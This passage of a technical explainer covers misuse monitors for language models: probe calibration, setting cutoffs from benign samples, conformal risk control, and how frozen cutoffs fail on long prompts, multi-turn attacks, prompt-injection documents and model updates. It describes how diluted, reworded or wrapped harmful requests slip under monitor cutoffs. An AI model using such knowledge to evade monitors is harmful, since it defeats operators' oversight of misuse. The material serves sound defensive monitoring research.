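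An operator who wants to block harmful answers should therefore report the first of the two rates separately. This requires sampling the protected model's replies and reading them to judge whether they help, not just searching them for phrases like "I can't help". Mishra and colleagues used such a search, and a check of 135 replies it had counted as answers found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words.

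The result also depends on the pairing of monitor and model. When Karne replaced Gemma with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the number of answered indirect requests rose from 340 to 482. The text guards' scores stayed the same because they depend only on the request, but the set of requests on which an alarm mattered changed.

When an agent acts over many steps, the monitor also has to raise the alarm in time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) counts a detection only if the first alarm comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment it carries out the attacker's goal. Its text-reading monitors had AUROCs of up to 0.95 on attacks that users had split into innocent-looking steps, but all of them were poor at raising the alarm within this period.

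### How far the result extends

Karne tested the monitors that read activations on only one model, Gemma. The check on Qwen3-32B covered only the four text guards, and in that check gpt-oss-safeguard caught about the same share of answered and refused indirect requests. Mishra and colleagues' results make it less likely that Gemma is unusual. Across their 15 models, monitors that read the last token before the reply caught refused requests four to six times as often as answered ones, although those figures depend on the crude phrase search.

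A bigger limitation is that a language model wrote nearly all of the indirect versions, and people who want dangerous help may phrase their requests differently. The study shows that wording can move a harmful request below the cutoff, but not how often this happens in real traffic. It also counts a request as answered if the model helped once in eight attempts, so some of the misses are requests that the model would usually refuse.

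Alarms on refused requests can also be useful, because they are evidence about the user. When the aim is to find dangerous people, it makes little difference whether the model refused their requests. O'Leary (2026), a vice president at OpenAI, described one case in a letter to the Canadian government. In June 2025 an automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers saw the case, and OpenAI closed the account but didn't contact the police. O'Leary wrote that under its revised rules the company would now contact them. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports how often the company now does so.

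An alarm on a request the model refuses can help catch a later one that it answers. Someone whose blunt request fails may try again in softer words, and the second attempt will probably score lower. But the first alarm raises the probability that the user's next request is harmful, and by the cost rule a higher base rate justifies a lower cutoff. A monitor could apply that lower cutoff to the second attempt if it tracked alarms by user instead of scoring each request separately.

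## Is the score a probability, and how much data does it take to set a cutoff?

Under the cost rule, a monitor should raise an alarm when a request is likely enough to be harmful. Most probes output a score between 0 and 1 that looks like that probability. Engineers use the word "calibration" both for turning this score into a real probability and for choosing a cutoff that keeps false alarms below a limit. These two tasks need different data.

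A score is calibrated as a probability if it matches observed frequencies, so that 70% of the texts scoring 0.7 are harmful. Improving calibration doesn't necessarily change which alarms a monitor can raise. If an engineer squares the scores of the ten prompts from the first section, 0.97 becomes 0.94 and 0.64 becomes 0.41, but the prompts stay in the same order, so squaring the cutoff as well flags the same prompts.

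| Scores | Cutoff | Harmful prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Squared | 0.5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Squared | 0.25 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Squaring the scores keeps the prompts in the same order, so every cutoff on the old scale has an equivalent on the new one, and the ROC curve stays the same. This is true of any transformation that always gives a higher result for a higher score. Squaring does change the calibration, though. If we treat the scores as probabilities, the original ones add up to 5.9 expected harmful prompts and the squared ones to 4.3, while the true number is five.

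The alarms produced by a cutoff of 0.5 therefore depend on how the scores are scaled. That cutoff is the best choice only if the scores are well calibrated for the traffic the monitor will see and a miss is exactly as bad as a false alarm.

### Measuring and improving calibration

To check calibration, engineers group texts by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its texts that are harmful. A reliability diagram plots the average score horizontally and the harmful share vertically, so a calibrated probe's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size. If 600 texts average 0.1 and 5% are harmful, while 400 texts average 0.9 and 70% are harmful, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11.

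A low ECE doesn't make a probe useful. If half the test texts are harmful, a probe that gives every text a score of 0.5 has an ECE of zero but can't tell harmful texts from harmless ones.

Platt scaling is the simplest way to improve calibration. It replaces the sigmoid output σ(s) with σ(as + b), and fits a and b to labelled texts that the probe didn't train on. An a below 1 pulls overconfident scores towards 0.5, while b moves all scores up or down. The ranking doesn't change as long as a is positive. *LProp* (2026), which estimates how likely a language-model agent is to fail, fitted a and b to between 103 and 123 examples per setting and left every AUROC unchanged.

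Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a step function that never decreases, averaging the labels of neighbouring texts wherever they are out of order. Suppose six texts, from the lowest score to the highest, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means harmful. The third and fourth are out of order, so both receive 0.5 and the new scores are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. This creates ties, and no cutoff can separate tied texts. An operator who uses isotonic regression to estimate probabilities should therefore keep the original scores for setting the cutoff.

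Isotonic regression is so flexible that it can also fit noise. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained linear probes to recognise incorrect medical answers in four small models and tested them on four styles of writing. They fitted each correction on only about 100 statements. The mean ECE was 0.341 before correction, 0.234 after isotonic regression and 0.135 after Platt scaling. *NEXUS* (2026), which scores the risk of an agent's planned actions, used Platt scaling because it had few examples, and reports an ECE of 0.013 on 128 test cases.

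A probe with an ECE below 0.05 usually counts as well calibrated, but on a test set of only 100 statements spread over ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance. An ECE of 0.135 on such a test set is therefore only weak evidence of poor calibration. The original 0.341 is much too large for chance to explain, so the raw scores clearly weren't probabilities.

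Text guards have similar calibration problems. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, a 2024 study, found that Llama Guard's ECE averaged 31.7% on answers from ten models. Temperature scaling, which is Platt scaling with b fixed at zero, reduced it only to 29.0%.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested 13 newer guards on seven datasets. The average ECE ranged from 8.75%, for the guard they built, to 25.77%. On the ToxicChat dataset, a version of Qwen3Guard ranked texts best, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.905, compared with 0.820 for NVIDIA's NemoGuard. At a cutoff of 0.5, however, its F1 was 0.69, while NemoGuard's was 0.77. Someone comparing the two guards at 0.5 would reject Qwen3Guard even though it ranks texts better, and moving its cutoff would probably fix the problem.

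A guard's measured calibration also depends on the mix of harmful and benign texts in the test set. The smaller Granite Guardian model had an ECE of 3% on one set of model answers and 65% on a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Because those prompts were all harmless, any guard that gave them substantial scores was bound to look overconfident.

### Correcting for a different base rate

Engineers often train probes on equal numbers of harmful and benign texts, or weight the two classes equally, which has much the same effect. A probe calibrated on such a mix greatly overestimates the probability of harm in deployment, where harm is rare.

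As in the cost rule, the odds that a text is harmful are its likelihood ratio times the odds set by the base rate. Only the second factor changes in deployment, so

corrected odds = original odds × (deployment odds / training odds)

If half the training texts are harmful, the training odds are 1 to 1. If one request in 10,000 is harmful in deployment, the deployment odds are 1 to 9,999. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. The corrected odds are therefore 99/9,999, or about 0.0099, and the corrected probability is just under 1%.

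| Probe's output | Original odds | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.98% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 9.1% |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 50% |

This correction is equivalent to subtracting ln(9,999), or 9.21, from every text's raw score s, so the ranking stays the same. The correction is useful mainly because it lets an operator apply the cost rule directly. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm when the corrected probability exceeds about 0.1%, which is equivalent to a cutoff of 0.91 on the uncorrected scale. An operator who applied the 0.1% cutoff to the uncorrected scale would flag almost everything.

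The correction assumes that training and deployment differ only in their mix of harmful and benign texts, so harmful requests in deployment must resemble the harmful training texts, and benign requests the benign ones. It also requires scores near 1 to be very accurate. A reliability diagram usually groups outputs from 0.9 to 1 together, but here they correspond to probabilities from 0.09% to 100%. Checking whether an output of 0.9999 should have been 0.999 would take many thousands of texts with scores that high. For rare harms, the corrected probability is therefore a rough guide at best.

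### Setting a cutoff from benign scores

An operator with a false-alarm limit can set a cutoff without converting scores to probabilities. The cutoff is the score that the allowed share of benign texts exceeds. An estimate of this score from a sample is called an empirical quantile. The sample should be separate from the training data, because training lowers the scores of the benign examples it uses, and a cutoff based on them would be too low.

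The sample's false-alarm rate only estimates the true one. The cutoff is set at the r-th highest of m benign scores. If the benign cases are independent and come from the same distribution as future traffic, the true rate follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, whatever the shape of the score distribution. This assumes no ties, but if there are ties, raising an alarm only above the cutoff keeps the rate at least as low. The table shows how far the true rate could be from an intended 1%.

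| Benign cases | Cutoff | Range containing the true rate 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Highest score | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 10th highest | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 100th highest | 0.8% to 1.2% |

An operator who uses 100 benign cases to set a cutoff for a 1% false-alarm rate could easily get a rate of 3%. Karne's 10,000 benign prompts were enough to make a 1% limit meaningful.

An operator who can't accept that risk can choose a stricter cutoff, so that the true rate is within the limit α with a confidence of 1 − δ. The strictest cutoff the sample supports is its highest score. Let t be the score that exactly a fraction α of all benign cases exceed. Using the highest score in the sample breaks the limit only if it is below t, which requires all m sampled scores to be below t. Each one is below t with probability 1 − α, so the chance of failure is

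(1 − α)^m

This must be at most δ. Taking logarithms gives m log(1 − α) ≤ log δ. Because log(1 − α) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the minimum sample sizes are:

| False-alarm limit | Independent benign cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, the minimum number of cases is 3 divided by the limit. With fewer cases, no score in the sample is high enough to support the guarantee. Gao's 23 cases for the web agent, for example, were fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% limit. The cases must also be independent, so 59 messages from three users would not count as 59 cases.

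A sample that barely reaches the minimum gives a very strict cutoff. With more data, the operator can set the cutoff at the second-highest score, then the third, and so on. Gao's three other settings show the effect at a 5% limit. The last column shows what the bell-curve probe with a d′ of 2 would detect at each row's average false-alarm rate.

| Benign cases | Cutoff | Average false-alarm rate | Detection rate, d′ = 2 |
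|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | Highest score | 1.4% | 42% |
| 100 | 2nd highest | 2.0% | 48% |
| 372 | 12th highest | 3.2% | 56% |
| Unlimited | Exact 5% point | 5% | 64% |

With 69 cases, the operator gives up about a third of the possible detections in exchange for certainty about false alarms, so collecting far more than the minimum makes sense.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the probe's quality and doesn't cover detection of harmful cases. A probe that outputs random numbers would also meet it, while flagging harmful cases no more often than benign ones. The guarantee also fails if future benign traffic differs from the sample, as seems to have happened in Gao's AgentDojo test.

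### Conformal risk control

Some operators may accept a limit that holds only on average, which takes less data. Suppose a cutoff flags k of n benign cases. If a new benign case is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks by score, it has a (k + 1)/(n + 1) chance of raising an alarm. The operator picks the lowest cutoff that keeps this chance within the limit.

This is an example of conformal risk control, which works for any kind of loss that can only grow as the cutoff falls. Writing R for the average loss on the n cases and ε for the limit, the general condition is

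(n/(n + 1)) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

If k of n benign cases cause false alarms, R is k/n and the left side becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1). A 5% limit then needs at least 19 benign cases instead of 59, and a 1% limit needs at least 99 instead of 299.

The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Independent cases from one distribution are exchangeable, but benign requests from last month and this month may not be if users have started asking about something new. The guarantee is also an average over all the samples the operator might have drawn, which may not be very reassuring to an operator who will set one cutoff and use it for months. With 19 cases and the highest score as the cutoff, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% is 0.95^19, or 38%.

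Schirmer and colleagues compared conformal risk control with three other methods for their step-by-step monitors. One, called UCB, also uses a single cutoff but puts an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate, so the limit holds with high probability for the particular sample.

The other two are versions of a method called e-valuator. After each step, it estimates how many times more likely the scores so far would be in an unsafe sequence than in a safe one. This requires training a separate estimator for each step and dividing out the base rate of unsafe sequences in the training data. The "anytime" version raises an alarm when the estimated ratio reaches 1 divided by the false-alarm limit, which is 20 for a 5% limit. The "PAC" version sets its alarm threshold from the highest ratios in a sample of safe sequences.

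The researchers first tested the monitors on solutions to math problems from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of them, and from a small Mistral model, which solved 26%. A separate model scored each step. Only the anytime version exceeded its false-alarm limits, at the 5% and 10% settings on Mistral's solutions. Its guarantee assumes exact ratios, but the monitor uses estimates.

UCB and the PAC version detected about the same number of wrong solutions, and conformal risk control detected more than UCB because its cutoff is less strict. The single-cutoff monitors raised their correct alarms about halfway through a solution, much earlier than the e-valuators did. Earlier alarms are a considerable advantage for a monitor that should stop a harmful answer before the user has read it.

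The quality of the scores mattered more than the method. On FineHarm, a set of harmful exchanges, the scores came from a model trained for that dataset, and the single-cutoff monitors detected almost everything. On conversations where people had tried to provoke harmful answers, the scores came from Llama Guard, and no method reached 80% detection. On Mistral's mathematics, detection at a 30% false-alarm limit fell from over 90% to about 50% when the researchers replaced a separate model's scores with the probabilities Mistral had assigned to its own tokens.

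Schirmer and colleagues also show that an operator can limit missed cases instead, by setting the cutoff from unsafe examples alone. The sample-size formula is the same, so guaranteeing 95% detection with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmful cases. With exactly 59, the cutoff has to be the lowest score among them. For the probe with a d′ of 2, that cutoff would typically flag more than half of benign requests.

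### When harmful examples are scarce

Few operators have 59 independent examples of the harm they worry about most. An operator with 10,000 benign prompts and 20 harmful ones can estimate a false-alarm rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points. If the monitor catches 15 of the 20 harmful prompts, its detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 91%. Narrowing that interval to five percentage points on either side would take about 290 harmful prompts. They would need to be independent, because twenty rewordings of one attack provide little more information than a single prompt.

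Training a probe takes few harmful examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using as few as one positive example. They compared training on equal numbers of positives and negatives with training on the same positives plus every available negative (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

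For the five best types of probe, the extra negatives raised detection at a 1% false-alarm rate by an average of 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonesty when training included one to ten positive examples. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain for spam fell to under 2 points. The extra negatives also made the probes slightly worse at detecting spam in text messages, which they hadn't trained on, so some of the gain may have come from learning what ordinary emails look like.

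Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write new spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised detection by 10 points, about as much as doubling the real ones. Performance fell when they generated ten or twenty times as many, apparently because the probes began to learn the style of the generated messages. Synthetic examples may work less well for harms that the generating model doesn't understand as well as spam.

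These detection rates come from test sets in which half the examples were positive. The researchers could measure how well a probe trained on three examples worked because they had held out many more for testing. An operator with only three examples could train the same probe but would have almost no idea of its detection rate.

An operator with no harmful examples can look for texts that are unlike the benign ones. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) clustered the sparse-autoencoder features of safe texts. They then scored each new text by its distance from the nearest cluster, or by its reconstruction error under an autoencoder adapted to that cluster. On five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the best detectors trained only on safe texts, including some older methods, caught 46–73% of unsafe cases at a 5% false-alarm rate.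 A linear probe trained with unsafe examples caught 91–96%.

A detector of this kind tends to flag unfamiliar text as dangerous. When Chen and colleagues added two new kinds of harmless text to the test, the simpler detector's AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 across six models, and was worse than random on three. They then adjusted the scores within each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. Unlike Platt scaling, this can change the ranking of texts from different clusters, and the AUROC rose to at least 0.96 on every model. The method still needed some harmful examples to handle unfamiliar harmless text.

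## Does the cutoff hold when the inputs change?

A cutoff set on a benign sample keeps its false-alarm rate only while new benign inputs resemble that sample. In a study of Google's Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues set cutoffs on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to a million tokens, conversations with several turns and honest questions about security.

### How Google chose the cutoff

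The researchers didn't set a limit on false alarms. For each probe, they chose the cutoff with the lowest weighted error on validation data. The weights were 50 for the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for the share of attacks missed and 2 for the false-alarm rate on benign security questions. But the validation data contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the weight of 2 affected only the error reported on the test data. The cutoff minimised

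50 × false-alarm rate + 5 × miss rate

An extra percentage point of false alarms is therefore worth accepting only if it raises the detection rate by at least ten points, which means β in the cost rule is 10. This implies that a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm if one request in 10,000 is an attack, and about 10,000 times as bad if one in 100,000 is.

The weight of 2 looks lenient, and the researchers do accept occasional false alarms on security questions. However, the weights apply to rates, and benign security questions are probably much rarer than ordinary prompts. If there are 1,000 ordinary prompts for each benign security question, flagging one security question adds 40 times as much to the test error as flagging one ordinary prompt.

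An earlier version of the rule gave misses a weight of 1, which makes β equal to 50. The table shows results for the type of probe the researchers eventually selected.

| | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Benign security questions flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |

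Some of the difference may come from the probes themselves. The researchers trained 100 copies of each type and kept the one with the lowest weighted validation error, so changing the weighting could change which copy they kept.

### Why long inputs break a cutoff set on short ones

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when a prompt's mean raw score is above 0. Ordinary tokens average −2, and a harmful passage of 100 tokens averages 3. A prompt of n tokens that contains the passage then has a mean of −2 + 500/n. At 200 tokens the mean is 0.5, which raises an alarm. Beyond 250 tokens the mean is below the cutoff, so the monitor misses the passage. At 900,000 tokens the mean is −1.9994.

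Lowering the cutoff for long prompts wouldn't solve this. In a prompt of n tokens, the passage raises the mean score by 500/n. If token scores are independent with a standard deviation of 5, benign means have a standard deviation of 5/√n. Dividing the increase by this standard deviation gives a d′ of 100/√n, which is 5 at 400 tokens, 1 at 10,000 and about 0.1 at 900,000. At 900,000 tokens, the ranking is hardly better than chance, so no cutoff can reliably separate prompts containing the passage from benign ones.

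Attention probes can have the same problem because they take a weighted average. If each of ten harmful tokens has 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, the ten together make up 60% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but 0.16% in a 900,000-token prompt.

Taking the maximum score across tokens avoids dilution but gives longer benign prompts more chances to score high. Suppose 1% of benign 1,000-token prompts contain a token above the cutoff. A benign 900,000-token prompt is 900 times as long, so if tokens were independent, its probability of staying below the cutoff would be 0.99^900, or about 0.01%, and nearly every prompt of that length would raise an alarm.

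The rise in false alarms is easier to fix than dilution. If token scores are normally distributed, raising the cutoff from 4.3 to 5.6 standard deviations above the mean brings the false-alarm rate back to 1%. The monitor would still catch a harmful token that scores 7 standard deviations above the mean.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) provides some evidence that averaging worsens the ranking itself. Its probes detect made-up claims in a model's answers. On one model, maximum pooling gave an AUROC 8.1 points higher than mean pooling with answers limited to 256 tokens, and 12.1 points higher with a limit of 1,024.

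To test Gemini's probes, Kramár and colleagues added whole code repositories to ordinary coding prompts, bringing the average length above 900,000 tokens. They made long attacks in a similar way, placing a harmful request before the code, after it or just before the last repository.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
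|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention, with a maximum at test time | 8.4% | 0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The probes perform fairly similarly on short prompts, so testing only on short prompts would have given little warning that one probe misses nearly every long attack and another flags almost half of long harmless prompts.

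The selected probe builds on the rolling average that McKenzie and colleagues introduced. It computes an attention-weighted average within every ten-token window and takes the highest one. A ten-token harmful passage can fill a window by itself, so the rest of a long prompt doesn't dilute it. Averaging within the window also reduces the effect of a single stray token. But longer prompts have more windows that could trigger a false alarm, which may be why the false-alarm rate rises from 0.7% to 1.2%.

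Changing how the attention probe combines its token scores made the cutoff hold about as well as training the probe on long prompts, and took much less compute. Training on long prompts took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones.

### Conversations and security questions

The selected probe handles changes in input length well but is less reliable when inputs change in other ways. It flags 6.7% of short benign security questions, almost ten times its rate on ordinary prompts. On conversations that start innocently and turn malicious over several turns, it misses 26% of attacks, compared with 8.6% of short ones. It also flags 11% of similar conversations that stay harmless.

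Missed attacks and false alarms are both more common on conversations, so moving the cutoff can only reduce one by increasing the other. The linear probe with a moving average misses 5% of multi-turn attacks but flags 75% of the harmless conversations.

The figures for harmless conversations are rough. All the reported rates are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test set had only 61 harmless conversations and that the selected probe flagged seven of them. The probe's actual false-alarm rate on such conversations could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%.

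Language models that read the text make similar errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14% of the benign security questions and 20% of the harmless conversations, while the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55% of long attacks. These models gave a yes-or-no answer without a numerical cutoff, so a badly placed cutoff can't be the only reason monitors fail on new inputs.

### New benign inputs, new attacks and new base rates

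A change in traffic can affect the false-alarm rate, the detection rate or only the share of alarms that are real attacks. The next table applies the selected probe's measured rates to hypothetical traffic. In the first row, 1% of benign requests are security questions, 10% of attacks are multi-turn and one request in 10,000 is an attack. Each later row changes one of these figures.

| Traffic | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Alarms per million requests | Share of alarms that are real |
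|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.76% | 90% | 7,690 | 1.2% |
| Half of benign requests are security questions | 3.7% | 90% | 37,140 | 0.2% |
| Half of attacks are multi-turn | 0.76% | 83% | 7,680 | 1.1% |
| One request in 1,000 is an attack | 0.76% | 90% | 8,490 | 11% |

A new mix of benign requests changes the false-alarm rate, and a new mix of attacks changes the detection rate. If only the share of requests that are attacks changes, both rates stay the same, but the probability that an alarm is real changes, and so does the cutoff that best balances false alarms against missed attacks.

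An operator who watches only the number of alarms will notice the new security questions at once but miss the drop in detection, which removes about seven alarms out of 7,690. Even if the monitor stopped detecting attacks altogether, it would still raise about 7,600 alarms per million requests. The operator has to keep testing the monitor on known attacks to notice such a failure.

### Tests of frozen cutoffs

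Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested a score based on how strongly a Llama model attends to a few inserted vectors. They used 500 safe prompts to set a cutoff with a 1% false-alarm rate, then applied the same cutoff to other datasets. On new prompts from the original source, the false-alarm rate was 1.2%. On WildJailbreak, which contains harmful and harmless prompts in adversarial wording, it fell to 0.2%.

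A frozen cutoff can keep false alarms below the limit while the monitor misses most harmful prompts. On one set of new prompts, the monitor detected only 3% of the harmful ones, while a cutoff suited to the new data would have detected 25%. On another set, a cutoff meant for a 1% false-alarm rate was above every score, so the monitor blocked nothing.

Luo and colleagues conclude that cutoffs fail before rankings do. On WildJailbreak, the AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850, while F1 at a cutoff of 0.5 fell from 0.925 to 0.559. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because F1 also depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. When they gave harmful and harmless prompts equal total weight, a cutoff chosen on the original data had an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, compared with 0.796 for the best possible cutoff. Some other internal scores had much larger gaps, the largest being 0.420 against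 0.725. The stricter 1% cutoff depends on a few of the highest-scoring harmless prompts, which may be why it transferred so badly even for the main score.

The same study also put 100 harmful requests inside wrappers such as role-play or a claim of authorisation. A cutoff meant to give 5% false alarms caught 55% of the plain requests but only 35% of the wrapped ones. It caught just 4 of the 27 wrapped requests that led Llama to produce something harmful, which fits Karne's finding that monitors mostly catch what the model refuses.

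In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for a model in the text it reads. These detectors use text instead of activations but have the same kind of cutoff. Biswas set each detector's cutoff to flag 1% of ordinary direct prompts, then left it unchanged. Each cell below gives the share of benign inputs flagged, then the share of attacks missed.

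| Inputs | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts | 1.0%, 54.8% | 1.0%, 53.2% | 1.0%, 31.2% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 1.3%, 13.6% | 16.6%, 1.0% | 8.8%, 8.1% |
| Documents with instructions that hijack the task | 39.7%, 69.3% | 14.5%, 69.3% | 0.1%, 80.5% |
| Harmless prompts with suspicious words | 46.0%, no attacks | 19.2%, no attacks | 2.9%, no attacks |

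Length can't explain the results on documents, since the median input there had only 19 tokens.

The detectors failed on documents for different reasons. ProtectAI-v2 had an AUROC of 0.42, so it scored attacks lower than harmless documents more often than not. When Biswas reset its cutoff to flag 1% of the documents, it missed 99% of the attacks. The judge distinguished attacks from harmless documents much better, with an AUROC of 0.909, but its frozen cutoff was too strict, flagging only 0.1% of harmless documents.

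Biswas goes too far in attributing the judge's misses purely to the cutoff. If the scores for attacks and harmless inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.909 detects only about a third of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. Resetting the cutoff would probably help, but the judge would still miss many attacks.

Frozen cutoffs can fail even when the change in inputs seems small. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a detector based on text similarity raised no alarms on 192 benign replies from each of two models. With new task templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's benign replies and 36% of the other's. Zero alarms in 192 replies is good evidence of a false-alarm rate below about 1.6%, but only for replies from the same distribution. The templates and formats changed together, so the test can't show which caused the extra alarms.

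### Separate cutoffs for different inputs

If one cutoff doesn't suit all inputs, an operator can use several. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, studied this for detectors of AI-written text, where a false alarm means accusing a human writer of using AI. These detectors average a score over tokens. Suppose a cutoff is z standard deviations above the human mean at length n₀. If the mean doesn't depend on length, the false-alarm rate at length n is

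1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

Short texts have more variable averages, so a rate of 1% becomes 5% at half the original length and 12% at a quarter.

The mean score for human-written text can also change with length. With cutoffs meant to flag 5% of 200-token human-written passages, the Binoculars detector flagged 29% of ten-token ones. Another detector, which uses average token log-likelihood, flagged only 1%, because its scores for human-written text are lower on short passages. An operator therefore has to measure the effect of length for each detector.

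Setting a separate cutoff for each of six passage lengths brought every detector's average false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points of 5%. With a single cutoff for all passages of 10 to 100 tokens, Binoculars flagged 10.6% of the shortest human passages and 1.4% of the longest.

Setting a separate cutoff for each narrow group of inputs takes more data. A 1% false-alarm limit requires at least 299 independent benign cases per cutoff, so covering every combination of six lengths and three kinds of text would take 18 cutoffs and 5,382 cases. A 0.1% limit would take almost 54,000. The cases also have to come from the same population as the inputs being monitored. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites a study in which resetting a cutoff on benign inputs from a different population left the false-alarm rate off target.

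Separate cutoffs for different kinds of input don't make detection rates equal. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the Binoculars detector caught 59% of AI-written passages with 200 tokens but only 11% of those with ten.

A cutoff can also be unfair, because an acceptable average can hide large differences between groups. At 50 tokens, a log-likelihood cutoff set to flag 5% of human-written passages across three kinds of text flagged 13.2% of those from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from news. Earlier studies found that such detectors often flag people writing in a second language. Janga and Zhan didn't test this, but they argue that such groups need their own calibration and testing. An operator would then have to know who belongs to each group, and that is much harder to determine than the length of a text.

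Gemini's probe puts people with honest security questions at a disadvantage. A higher cutoff for security questions would reduce their false alarms, but many real attacks look like security questions and would also pass. If attacks are more common among security questions than elsewhere, the cost rule may even give a lower cutoff for them, causing more refusals of honest users. Equalizing false-alarm rates and minimizing total cost can therefore require opposite changes to the cutoff.

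## Does the cutoff hold when the model is updated?

The tests so far changed the inputs but not the model. Companies also update the model by releasing new versions, training it further on new examples (fine-tuning), or storing its weights less precisely to save memory (quantization). A monitor that uses only the user's text still gives a prompt the same score after an update. An activation probe's score usually changes, because the updated model computes different activations from the same prompt. If the operator keeps using the same probe and cutoff, the share of benign requests flagged may go from 1% to 10%, or to almost none.

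### How a frozen cutoff goes wrong

A change in the activations affects the score only to the extent that it lies along the probe's direction. The three-number example in the first section had weights of (0.8, 0.3, −0.4). If an update adds (0.5, 0, 0) to every activation, every score rises by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Adding (0.3, −0.8, 0) instead moves the activations further but leaves every score unchanged, because 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.

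If an update adds the same amount c to every score, the texts keep their order, so the AUROC can't change. But the cutoff stays where it was. If it was z standard deviations above the benign mean, and c is also in standard deviations, the new false-alarm rate is

1 − Φ(z − c)

For a 1% false-alarm rate, z is 2.33. The table shows what happens to the probe with a d′ of 2.

| Change in every score | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
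|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.92 | 0.04% | 9% |
| −0.5 | 0.92 | 0.24% | 20% |
| None | 0.92 | 1% | 37% |
| +0.5 | 0.92 | 3.4% | 57% |
| +1 | 0.92 | 9.2% | 75% |

A rise of only 0.27 standard deviations doubles the false alarms. The relative increase is larger at stricter cutoffs. A rise of half a standard deviation multiplies a 5% false-alarm rate by 2.5, a 1% rate by 3.4 and a 0.1% rate by 4.8.

An update can also spread the scores out. If benign scores are normally distributed and their standard deviation becomes k times as large, the false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ((z − c)/k), where z is the cutoff's distance above the old benign mean and c is the upward shift in that mean, both in old standard deviations. With k = 1.2 and no shift, a 1% false-alarm rate rises to 2.6%. Adding a shift of half a standard deviation raises it to 6.4%. The ranking of the scores still doesn't change if the harmful scores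 shift and stretch in the same way.

### Sixteen updates of public models

To find out how often this happens, Shire and Kim trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts on open models and set each cutoff to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then replaced the model with a later version and kept the same probe and cutoff. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two sets of prompts, for a total of 18 cases. In each case they trained five probes and divided the benign prompts 1,000 times into one part for setting the cutoff and one for testing it. They averaged over these splits so that the result wouldn't depend on a single split.

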